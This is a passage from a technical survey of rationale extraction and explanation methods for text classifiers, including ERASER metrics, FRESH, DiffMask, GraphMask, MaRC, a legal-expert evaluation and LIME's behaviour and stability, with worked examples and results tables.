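| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.380 | 0.000 |
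| Movie Reviews | Sentiment | 774 | 0.920 | 0.322 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.718 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC | Is an answer correct? | 303 | 0.648 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense multiple choice | 28 | 0.476 | 0.000 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | 0.903 | 0.379 |

On FEVER, the model did much better than guessing although its rationales matched none of the evidence. Even random words would sometimes overlap with the annotations, so the selector probably kept almost nothing. The predictor may have relied on the wording of the claim instead. An empty rationale would then be faithful, since it would correctly indicate that the prediction used nothing from the document. But the problem can't be detected from the task score. When DeYoung and colleagues added human rationales to the training, the match rose from zero to 0.234, while the task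 score rose only from 0.718 to 0.719.

A closer match to human rationales doesn't guarantee better predictions either. DeYoung and colleagues also tested a pipeline of two BERT models, the first of which was trained on human rationales to select text. On FEVER, the pipeline did well on both measures, scoring 0.877 on the task and 0.812 on the match. On e-SNLI, it scored 0.701 on the match but only 0.733 on the task.

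*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) avoided the failure on FEVER with a model that predicts a label from the claim and each sentence separately, then uses the most confident prediction. Training weights each sentence's error by the model's confidence, so the model learns to be confident about sentences that lead to the right label. Without human rationales, it reached a task F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.902 for BERT on the full text, and its chosen sentences matched the annotated ones with an F1 of 0.797. Because the model never processes the document as a whole, it cannot predict a label from the full text and then select a sentence to match.

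This protection works only if single sentences are reliable evidence. On film reviews, the model's F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.90 for the full text, because a negative review can contain several sentences of praise. On MultiRC, it scored 0.65 from one sentence and BERT scored 0.67 from the whole passage, although every human rationale there has at least two sentences. A model can therefore make its prediction from a sentence that doesn't contain enough evidence for the answer. Glockner and colleagues found that word overlap between the sentence, the question and the answer accounted for many of these predictions.

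### Changing the score without changing the explanation

ERASER measures faithfulness, by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, only for methods that rank words. On Evidence Inference, attention matched human rationales far better than a random ranking (0.506 against 0.014), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, within 0.001 of the random ranking's. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words, since lower scores are better.

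Later papers have changed the definition of sufficiency, which can reverse the ranking of two rationales. In the film review, "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.04 and "superb, wonderful" has one of −0.06, so the pair ranks higher under ERASER's formula. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) subtracts the absolute change in probability from 1 so that higher values are better. "Superb" would then score 0.96 and the pair 0.94. The paper also measures comprehensiveness by masking one item at a time, because its system cites tens of items per patient and removing them all would leave little of the record. Masking one word at a time in the film review would miss most of the effect, since removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.12 and removing both words lowers it by 0.65.

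Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can also get better scores without changing its predictions or explanations. They added a detector that recognises whether an input is a full text, a rationale or the remainder of a text. The model gives its usual prediction for full texts, but reports complete confidence in the predicted class for rationales and no confidence in it for remainders. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of random words from 0.01 to 0.65. Sufficiency had less room to improve, because the unaltered model was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when given only the rationale. It was 77.7 per cent confident when given only the remainder.

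Ordinary models have no such detector, but Hase and colleagues found that they too can behave erratically on fragments. FRESH's predictor does not have this problem because it trains on fragments.

### Reviews from other domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained models on one set of film, Yelp or Amazon reviews and tested them on another, in 12 combinations. HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from a full-text network's in nine combinations, and FRESH's did not in five. They conclude that such models can be used on unfamiliar data.

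That is a generous reading, because a lack of significance over five runs is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Both models failed in one of the combinations they describe as comparable. When trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, a task with two classes, the full-text network scored 41.0 and HardKuma 47.2. FRESH's results depended heavily on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. With its best overall scoring method, it scored 88.1 when trained on SST and tested on Yelp (87.9 for the full text), but 59.3 when trained on Yelp and tested on SST (86.8 for the full text).

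Rationale length also depended on the training data. HardKuma kept 56.8 per cent of the words in SST sentences after training on SST, but 14.1 per cent after training on Yelp. A short rationale therefore doesn't necessarily mean the text contained little evidence.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured the sufficiency of word rankings for full-text BERT models, where higher scores are better. For a model trained on Yelp, the best ranking's lead over random words fell from 0.09 on Yelp to 0.04 on SST. The ranking's own score rose from 0.32 to 0.45, which made the explanations seem more faithful on unfamiliar data, but the score for random words rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging a method by its lead over random words.

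Across the scoring methods, sufficiency or comprehensiveness correlated significantly with FRESH's accuracy in only 4 of 36 comparisons. Each comparison covered only a handful of methods, so a real link could easily have failed to reach significance. Sufficiency is also measured on the original classifier, which never trained on fragments, whereas FRESH's accuracy is that of a new classifier trained only on fragments.

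### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether human rationales with good sufficiency are also useful for training. It used 14 tasks from six datasets and four transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters. An extra term in the loss pushed each model's attention towards the words people had marked.

This improved the average F1 on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT improved by 14 per cent at recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics but by only 1 per cent on familiar ones. Sufficiency did not reliably predict which tasks would benefit. For BERT, the correlation was −0.49. A negative correlation was expected, because lower sufficiency values are better, but with only six data points it was not significant. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to pick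 out the marked words.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and they rename it "contextual impact". The film review supports this reading, since the −0.06 for "superb, wonderful" comes from leaving out "thin". They also found that, in one task, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency than on the tenth with the lowest. This evidence is weaker because they calculated sufficiency from the probability of the correct label, so high values tend to pick out texts that the model already classifies correctly. A value of 0.6 is possible only if the model gives that label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, and a value of −0.6 only if it gives at most 0.4.

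They also compared longer and shorter rationales on a hate-speech dataset in which several people had marked each text. Rationales with every word that anyone had marked had better sufficiency than those with only the words everyone had marked, as expected, since the longer ones leave out less. But the longer rationales were also more helpful for training in most cases, so requiring full agreement had probably removed some useful words.

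## Word masks fitted to a finished model, and a test with lawyers

FRESH does not explain the original full-text classifier. One way to explain a finished classifier is to freeze its weights, hide some of the words and look for the smallest set of remaining words that keeps its output nearly unchanged. In the film review, the classifier gives 0.90 for the full text and 0.86 for "superb" alone. If a difference of 0.05 is acceptable, the explanation is that one word.

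A method can search for this set separately for each text, or it can train a second network to predict the mask. The second network is faster once trained, but the two approaches also produce masks that mean different things, which matters more than speed.

### Predicting the mask from hidden states

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which trains a small network, the interpreter, to predict masks for a frozen model. Models such as BERT process text in layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every word. The interpreter has one small classifier per layer, which takes a word's original vector and its hidden state at that layer and outputs 1 to keep the word or 0 to drop it. To explain the model from its first few layers, DiffMask multiplies the word's outputs for those layers,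 so a single zero drops the word.

DiffMask then runs the frozen model again on the masked text, with a replacement vector $b$ for every dropped word:

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Replacing a word with zeros would assume that a vector of zeros carries no information. DiffMask instead learns $b$, which is the same for all texts, together with the interpreter's weights $\phi$:

$$\min_{\phi, b} \sum_x \lVert z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(\hat{x})\big) \le m$$

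Here $f$ is the frozen model, $D$ measures how far its output has moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $m$ is the largest movement allowed. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, and the mask entries follow a hard concrete distribution. A word's final score is the probability that its mask is not zero.

De Cao and colleagues set the limit $m$ to 0.5 for sentiment, which is loose enough for a two-class prediction of 0.90 to fall to about 0.43 and reverse the label. Training also uses only one multiplier for the whole dataset, so it enforces the limit on average and not for each text.

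### Counting eights and ones

To test DiffMask against a known answer, De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a sequence of up to ten digits contains more of one digit than of another, for example more 8s than 1s. Its first layer combines each digit with the question but not with the other digits, and a recurrent layer then counts them. The network is right more than 99 per cent of the time, so it must count both digits. A faithful explanation in this example therefore includes every 8 and every 1.

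An exact search for the smallest sufficient set of digits returns a single 8. Given only that digit, the network still predicts that there are more 8s, but this isn't how it reached its prediction for the full sequence. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The search uses the final output to determine that a digit can be removed, but that output wasn't available when the network processed the digit.

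The interpreter avoids the mistake because its inputs are limited. After the first layer, all the 8s in a sequence have the same hidden state, so the interpreter cannot keep one and drop the rest. The states also don't show which digit is more common. Dropping the 1s would preserve the answer in sequences with more 8s but change it in sequences with more 1s, so the interpreter learns to keep both digits. Its scores for the hidden states had a divergence of 0.00 from the correct ones, compared with 0.27 for exact search.

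*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) reports a similar test on a network that processes graphs, which are sets of points joined by links (edges). The network's task was to determine whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. The paper's method, GraphMask, can either learn one masking rule from many graphs or fit a separate mask to each graph.

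| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, one rule for all graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Nearly all the edges that the separate searches kept were relevant, but the searches missed most of the relevant ones. The comparison between the two versions of GraphMask is the best evidence for the hindsight argument, because both versions have the same objective.

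The problem also appeared in a three-layer network that answers questions from several documents. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted masks to each example, 91.0 per cent of the kept edges were in the top layer and 0.4 per cent in the bottom one. Yet removing all the edges in the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the top layer. With the shared rule, about half of the kept edges were in the bottom layer.

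These counting tasks suit a shared rule unusually well. In a transformer, two copies of a word have different hidden states, so an interpreter could learn to keep only one copy. The states in later layers may also already contain the answer, so a mask based on them can have some hindsight too. De Cao and colleagues make this criticism of another method that uses later layers to choose its mask. A small interpreter may instead keep a word unnecessarily because it fails to detect that the model no longer uses it.

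### What BERT can drop, and when

On the five-class sentiment task SST, DiffMask masked 46.3 per cent of the input tokens, and BERT's F1 score changed from 37.9 to 38.3 per cent. F1 measures agreement with the correct labels, so it doesn't show how many individual predictions changed. The interpreter could drop determiners, pronouns and punctuation, but it kept adjectives and nouns for more layers. It also kept strongly positive and negative words longer than neutral ones, which makes the masks plausible as well.

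De Cao and colleagues also masked hidden states instead of words. BERT adds markers to the start and end of each text. These markers were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important, which a list of important words would not show. BERT probably gathers information from the sentence at these positions.

For question answering, they used a 24-layer BERT and passages from Wikipedia. One passage describes where two American football teams practised and stayed before the Super Bowl, and the question is where the Broncos practised. Exact search keeps only the answer, "Stanford University", and drops even the question. DiffMask keeps the question, the word for practising and the places that could be answers. The interpreter drops the Broncos' hotel only after 13 to 16 layers, which suggests that BERT treats it as a possible answer until then. When BERT gave a wrong answer,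 DiffMask still kept the words of the correct one about 60 per cent of the time.

The replacement vector can undermine an explanation. When De Cao and colleagues fitted both the mask and the vector to a single sentence, the method masked every hidden state in every layer, because the vector had adapted to that sentence and could produce the right output without any of the sentence's words. A vector shared by thousands of sentences with different labels cannot do this.

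### A new search for every text

MaRC, a method first published in 2023, does search separately for each text. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, blend each word's vector with that of a padding token, the filler that brings texts to equal length. BERT has learned to ignore padding, so it is a more familiar replacement than a vector of zeros. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text that the mask keeps, $\bar{x}$ the text that it removes, and $c$ the class to explain, MaRC minimises

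$$-\log p(c \mid \tilde{x}) + \log p(c \mid \bar{x}) + \alpha_1 \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\Big)^2 - \alpha_2\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

The four terms reward sufficiency, comprehensiveness, compactness and contiguity, in that order. For contiguity, each word has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, which controls how far the weight spreads to its neighbours:

$$z_j = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i \exp\Big(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{\sigma_i}\Big)\Big)$$

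Suppose "superb" has a weight of 6, and every other word in the film review has a weight of −3 and a width of 0.1. If the width of "superb" is also 0.1, the mask is almost 1 for "superb" and about 0.05 for the words on either side. With a width of 4, the mask rises to 0.84 for "is" and "and", and to 0.31 for "acting" and "the". The last term in the objective encourages such large widths.

Brinner and Zarrieß argue that a word needs its context, because "good" means something else after "not", and a reader must see the neighbouring words to know that "not" is absent. This is a sound reason to show the neighbours, but the width given to a word such as "superb" can bring its neighbours into the mask whether or not the classifier used them. The masks also never reach exactly zero, so the classifier still receives a little of every word during the search.

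Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier that was 96.5 per cent accurate. For the match with human spans in this table, a span counts as found if the overlap is more than half of the text the two spans cover together. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better.

| Method | Match with human words (F1) | Match with human spans (F1) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
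|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without contiguity | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| MaRC without comprehensiveness | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Shapley value sampling adds words in random orders and averages each word's effect on the output. It scored much better than MaRC on faithfulness, but MaRC matched the human annotations best. The contiguity term nearly doubled the match with human spans and lowered comprehensiveness by only 0.017. Brinner and Zarrieß chose MaRC's settings by how coherent the explanations looked, so its plausibility is partly a result of the tuning. Each explanation took two to three minutes.

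### Does the hindsight objection apply to MaRC?

Brinner and Zarrieß don't answer the objection in their paper, but the comprehensiveness term partly addresses it. In a sequence of four 8s and two 1s, a search for sufficiency alone keeps one 8. The remaining three 8s and two 1s still give the answer "more 8s", so MaRC's objective penalises this choice. Keeping two 8s would satisfy both terms, since the remaining digits are then tied. The mask would still omit two 8s and both 1s, although the network counted all of them.

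Omitting the 1s is defensible, because MaRC looks for evidence in favour of a class and the 1s are evidence against it. On this reading, the mask correctly shows which words would be enough for the prediction and would undo it if removed, but a reader who takes it as a list of everything the classifier used will be misled.

Sufficiency scores can't settle the matter, because the single 8 scores almost perfectly. Hase and colleagues treat good sufficiency and comprehensiveness as the goal, and recommend a separate search for each text. Their search starts from ten random masks and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that improve the score. It was the only method that consistently beat picking the best of many random masks. A gradient-based search, which is closer to MaRC's, did worse than random picking on all five datasets in their main comparison, where both were limited to about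 1,000 passes through the model.

A search can also exploit a model's erratic behaviour on fragments of text. On BoolQ, the search by Hase and colleagues reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points for ordinary models and 47.8 for models trained on incomplete texts. Learning one rule for many texts makes it harder to exploit the oddities of any single text.

Brinner and Zarrieß's later paper, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, keeps MaRC's weights and widths but has the classifier predict them as it classifies the text. This removes the slow search and applies one rule across the dataset. However, the mask comes from the end of the network, where the information needed for the classification is already available, so the design doesn't rule out hindsight. The method also requires training the classifier to produce masks, so it cannot explain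 a finished model.

### Human-rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, applied MaRC to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task is to decide from a case whether the court found a violation. They built a new dataset because earlier ones had counted many inadmissible cases, which the court never decided on their merits, as non-violations. In one of these datasets, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations really were. The new dataset has 1,573 non-violations and an equal number of violations.

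Namazov and colleagues used LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, as their classifier. It processed each case in chunks and reached an F1 of 0.77. They compared MaRC with ISR, a method by Chrysostomou and Aletras that tries several ways of scoring words and several rationale lengths for each text, then selects the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most. Namazov and colleagues set ISR to return several unbroken fragments of at least five tokens.

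They rescaled sufficiency so that 0 means the rationale is no better than a blank text and 1 means it restores the classifier's full confidence. For comprehensiveness, 1 means that removing the rationale lowers the classifier's confidence as much as blanking the whole text. Higher values are better for both. The last column gives the classifier's F1 when it receives only the rationale.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from rationale alone |
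|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC has the best faithfulness scores by a wide margin. Length doesn't explain its lead over ISR, since MaRC selected about 519 tokens per case and ISR about 570. But MaRC's objective rewards almost the same two quantities that these scores measure, and ISR's rule for choosing a rationale also favours comprehensiveness. Attention did best when the classifier had to predict the outcome from the rationale alone, and also under the retraining test ROAR. ISR did better than MaRC under ROAR.

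For the legal assessment, one expert marked the important passages in ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation in each. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life. A second expert then saw only the passages selected by the first expert, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. MaRC's rationales met neither criterion in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's met neither in nine.

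The second expert mainly complained that the fragments were incomprehensible. One fragment was "stated that, based", and others cut off a sentence just before the important fact. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events. These human rationales were still shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), so a strict length limit does not explain why MaRC's text was hard to follow.

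The verdicts come from one person and ten cases, but an earlier round gave similar results. Several experts judged individual fragments from five other cases, and by majority vote found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues also tried three open-weight language models, all from 2023 or 2024, as substitutes for the second expert. The best agreement was a kappa of 0.40, but its confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.71, is too wide to show whether such models could replace the expert.

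### What the lawyers could judge

The experts' verdict is good evidence that lawyers find these rationales implausible. It also shows that the rationales would be of little use to someone who has to justify a decision, whether or not they are faithful to the models. Namazov and colleagues also conclude that the models' reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts, but this follows only if the extracted fragments are the models' reasons.

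The second expert described the 25 fragments that ISR took from *Malayevy v. Russia* as random words. Fourteen of them contain a paragraph number, as in "the city . 6 . on an". The fragments would look equally senseless to a lawyer under any of three explanations. The classifier may really use these places, perhaps to gather information from the surrounding text, as BERT seems to do at its start and end markers. It may have learned a pattern in how the court's documents are laid out. Or ISR may have picked fragments whose removal disturbs the classifier even though they played little part in the original prediction.

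The expert and the classifier also had different tasks. The expert had to infer a violation from fragments taken out of their sentences, while the sufficiency score measures whether the fragments restore the classifier's confidence. A fragment can restore that confidence without being enough for an expert to infer a violation, or the reverse. The expert's approval would not have shown that the rationales were faithful either.

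## LIME applied to text

DiffMask and MaRC need gradients from inside the classifier. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model that people can query but not inspect. It gives a word a positive or negative coefficient rather than just keeping or dropping it. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

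### From deleted words to coefficients

For a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME works as follows:

1. It draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, and picks $s$ of the distinct words at random.
2. It deletes every occurrence of those words. The film review has ten distinct words (ignoring capital letters), and if LIME picks "the", three words disappear at once.
3. It runs the classifier on the shortened copy and records the probability.
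4. It repeats this until it has 5,000 copies, one of which is the original text.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that have lost few words.
6. It reports the coefficients of at most $K$ words.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, write the weight of a copy with $s$ deleted words as

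$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask that keeps everything. The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25, which is written as 25 in the software because distances there are multiplied by 100. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the LIME software, uses the same bandwidth and number of copies, and reports ten words.

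In the film review, a copy missing one distinct word has a weight of 0.98, one missing five has 0.50, and one missing nine has 0.02. On average, a copy is missing 5.5 of the ten distinct words. LIME's "local" explanation therefore depends heavily on texts with about half their words missing.

The objective combines misfit and complexity:

$$\min_g \; \sum_i \pi_i \big(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

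Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ a shortened copy, $z_i$ its mask and $g$ the linear formula. The complexity $\Omega$ is infinite if the formula uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise. To choose up to six words, the current LIME package by default adds one word at a time. To choose more than six, it fits the formula with all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. These methods have replaced the lasso as the default. The package also returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the formula reproduces.

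### A three-word review

Suppose the review is "Honestly not good" and the classifier ignores "honestly". Its predicted probability that a text is positive is 0.90 if the text contains "good" without "not", 0.10 if it contains both, and 0.50 if "good" is missing.

The calculation is easiest if each of the eight possible combinations of words counts once and equally. The coefficient of a word is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" this is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. For "good" it is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. The fitted formula is 0.70, minus 0.40 if "not" is present:

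| Words present (with or without "honestly") | Classifier | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| not, good | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.70 |

"Good" has a coefficient of zero because it raises the probability by 0.40 without "not" and lowers it by 0.40 with "not". A reader of the explanation would expect deleting "good" to change nothing, but it would raise the classifier's output from 0.10 to 0.50. An exact formula would need a term for the pair. It would start at 0.50, add 0.40 if "good" is present, and subtract 0.80 if "not" and "good" are both present. LIME has terms only for single words, while Anchors, a later method, gives rules that can combine several.

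LIME's sampling and weights make the explanation less accurate in this example. LIME removes at least one word from every copy it samples, so the full review appears only once among the 5,000. The coefficients are −0.47 for "not", +0.14 for "honestly" and −0.07 for "good", and the formula gives the full review 0.37 instead of 0.10. "Honestly" gets a positive coefficient because most of the weight falls on copies with one word missing. Among these copies, if "honestly" is present, "not" or "good" must be missing, and the probability is higher. With a limit of two words, LIME would report "not" and "honestly" and leave out "good". This effect shrinks in longer texts, where Mardaoui and Garreau find that the coefficients of irrelevant words are roughly proportional to $1/d$ when the bandwidth is large.

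### Classifiers with known features

To test LIME against a known answer, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each classifier to at most ten words per review. They then had LIME report ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each set. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often does not change the prediction.

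This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in simple classifiers, but the test was easy. The limit of ten was large enough to cover every relevant word. Recall also doesn't penalise irrelevant words, so if a tree used four words for a review, the other six on LIME's list didn't lower its score. The test ignored the size and sign of the coefficients, and it used 15,000 copies per review, three times the software's default.

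LIME also exposed a flaw in a classifier trained to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts, but the explanations contained words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words reached 69.0 per cent.

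### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values that depend on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau proved this for LIME without a limit on the number of words. If the classifier's output never exceeds $M$ in size, the coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of their final values with probability at least $1-\eta$ once the number of copies $n$ reaches, up to a constant,

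$$\max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\} \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

For probabilities, $M$ is 1 and the $d^9$ term is larger, so doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the sample size needed for the guarantee by 512. The bandwidth matters even more, because at the default of 0.25, $e^{10/\nu^2}$ is about $10^{69}$. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about an explanation from 5,000 copies.

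In practice, LIME's coefficients converge much faster than Mardaoui and Garreau's bound suggests. They ran LIME 100 times on Yelp reviews with about 30 distinct words and found that 5,000 copies gave coefficients close to the predicted values, while with 50 copies the coefficients varied greatly. They suspect that the bound grows too fast with the number of distinct words, $d$, since a text with more distinct words gave similar results. But their experiments used small decision trees and linear models, so the results don't show how many copies LIME needs to explain a neural network.

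The formula for the final values is more useful than the guarantee. It is linear in the model, so the coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of each model's coefficients. For example, a random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of their explanations.

The formula also shows how LIME divides credit between words that act together. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if $p$ particular words are all present. In a long text with a large bandwidth, the formula gives each of them a coefficient of about

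$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for a pair and 0.3 for a group of three. In a long review, the pair term of −0.80 for "not good" would therefore become −0.40 for each word. This again cancels the +0.40 that "good" has on its own.

One of the trees in the paper outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, the same approximation gives "food" a coefficient of about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. Deleting only "about" from this review doesn't change the output, because "food" is enough. The 0.2 comes from copies with "food" deleted. The coefficients accurately describe how the tree treats shortened copies, but they could mislead someone who wants to know what would change the output for this review.

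For linear models, Mardaoui and Garreau consider inputs in the form of TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. If $\lambda_j$ is the model's coefficient for word $j$ and $\phi_j$ the word's TF-IDF value, LIME's coefficient is

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

LIME gives a word that adds 0.100 to the model's output a coefficient of about 0.136, which is larger by a factor of about 1.36. The factor exceeds 1 because the TF-IDF values are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and deleting some words increases the values of the rest. The factor is the same for every word, so the coefficients rank the words correctly even though they are about a third too large. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but it matched the experiments at the default of 0.25. At 0.05, it overstated the coefficients.

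Changing the bandwidth can reverse a coefficient's sign. In one Yelp review, "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The same happens to "good" in "Honestly not good", where the coefficient is −0.07 at the default bandwidth and +0.13 at a very large one. A small bandwidth gives most weight to nearly complete copies, in which "not" is usually present and "good" lowers the probability. A large bandwidth gives more weight to copies without "not", in which "good" raises the probability. Each sign is correct for the neighbourhood it describes. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice among LIME's weaknesses.

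### What the word limit leaves out

Suppose a classifier really did follow the formula 0.5, plus 0.3 for "superb", plus 0.3 for "wonderful", minus 0.2 for "thin". To keep the arithmetic simple, let every copy keep each word with a probability of one half, and give all copies equal weight. The best formulas with one, two and three words are then:

| Words allowed | Best formula | $R^2$ | Estimate for the full review (true value 0.90) |
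|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 + 0.3 superb | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.40 + 0.3 superb + 0.3 wonderful | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 + 0.3 superb + 0.3 wonderful − 0.2 thin | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A second word doubles $R^2$ but makes the estimate for the actual review worse. The two-word formula leaves out the only negative word, "thin", and makes up for it with a lower constant. This correction is right on average over the copies but wrong for a review that contains the word. $R^2$ measures the fit over all the copies, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the text being explained. The two-word explanation also doesn't show that any word counted against the film.

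The limit also breaks the linearity of explanations. Suppose one model gives a weight of 0.3 to "superb" and 0.2 to "ending", and another gives 0.3 to "wonderful" and 0.2 to "ending". With a limit of one word, their explanations are "superb" and "wonderful". The explanation of their sum is "ending", with a weight of 0.4, even though that word is in neither model's explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the limit $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, and they used a fixed value in their experiments. $K$ therefore reflects how much people can read, not how many words the classifier used.

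### Repeated runs and small edits

LIME deletes words at random, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this with BERT and two related classifiers. When they reran LIME on the same IMDb film reviews, which averaged 230 words, with the same classifier, only 82 to 83 per cent of the top five words stayed in the top five. They also varied the number of altered copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the resulting explanations with those from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 71.5 per cent for film reviews and 84.0 per cent for descriptions of medical symptoms, which averaged 29 words.

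They then replaced a few unimportant words with near-synonyms, chosen to disturb the explanation without changing the predicted class. In one description of a skin rash, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (from "joint pain") from third place to eleventh. On the film reviews, 72 to 75 per cent of the top five words stayed in the top five after such edits. Since 17 to 18 per cent dropped out with no edit, sampling noise alone, which more copies would reduce, could account for roughly two thirds of the turnover.

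Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the fewest edits that would change an explanation by a given amount. In one description of symptoms, replacing "really" with "truly" in "feeling really sick" left the two explanations only 49 per cent similar. A small change in ranking can produce a score this low because the measure gives half of its total to agreement on the top word. Swapping the top two words is enough to lower the similarity to 50 per cent.

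In another, more serious example of theirs, changing "while i play tennis" to "while i toy tennis" raised the weight of "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and its rank from seventh to first. However, "toy tennis" isn't normal English, so the classifier may have processed the new sentence differently, in which case a good explanation should change too. Knab and colleagues point out that users can't tell whether such instability comes from LIME or from the model.

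These results depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) give a pair of explanations whose similarity ranges from 10 to 90 per cent depending on the measure. They also searched for edits to the symptom descriptions that would cut similarity to 50 per cent. The search succeeded in 98 per cent of cases with the Jaccard index, which measures the share of words that two lists have in common, and in 8 per cent with a measure that compares rankings and spreads its weight over many positions. The Jaccard index counts replacing "vomit" with "puked" as losing one word and gaining another. When they gave credit for synonyms, the success rate with the Jaccard index also fell to 8 per cent.

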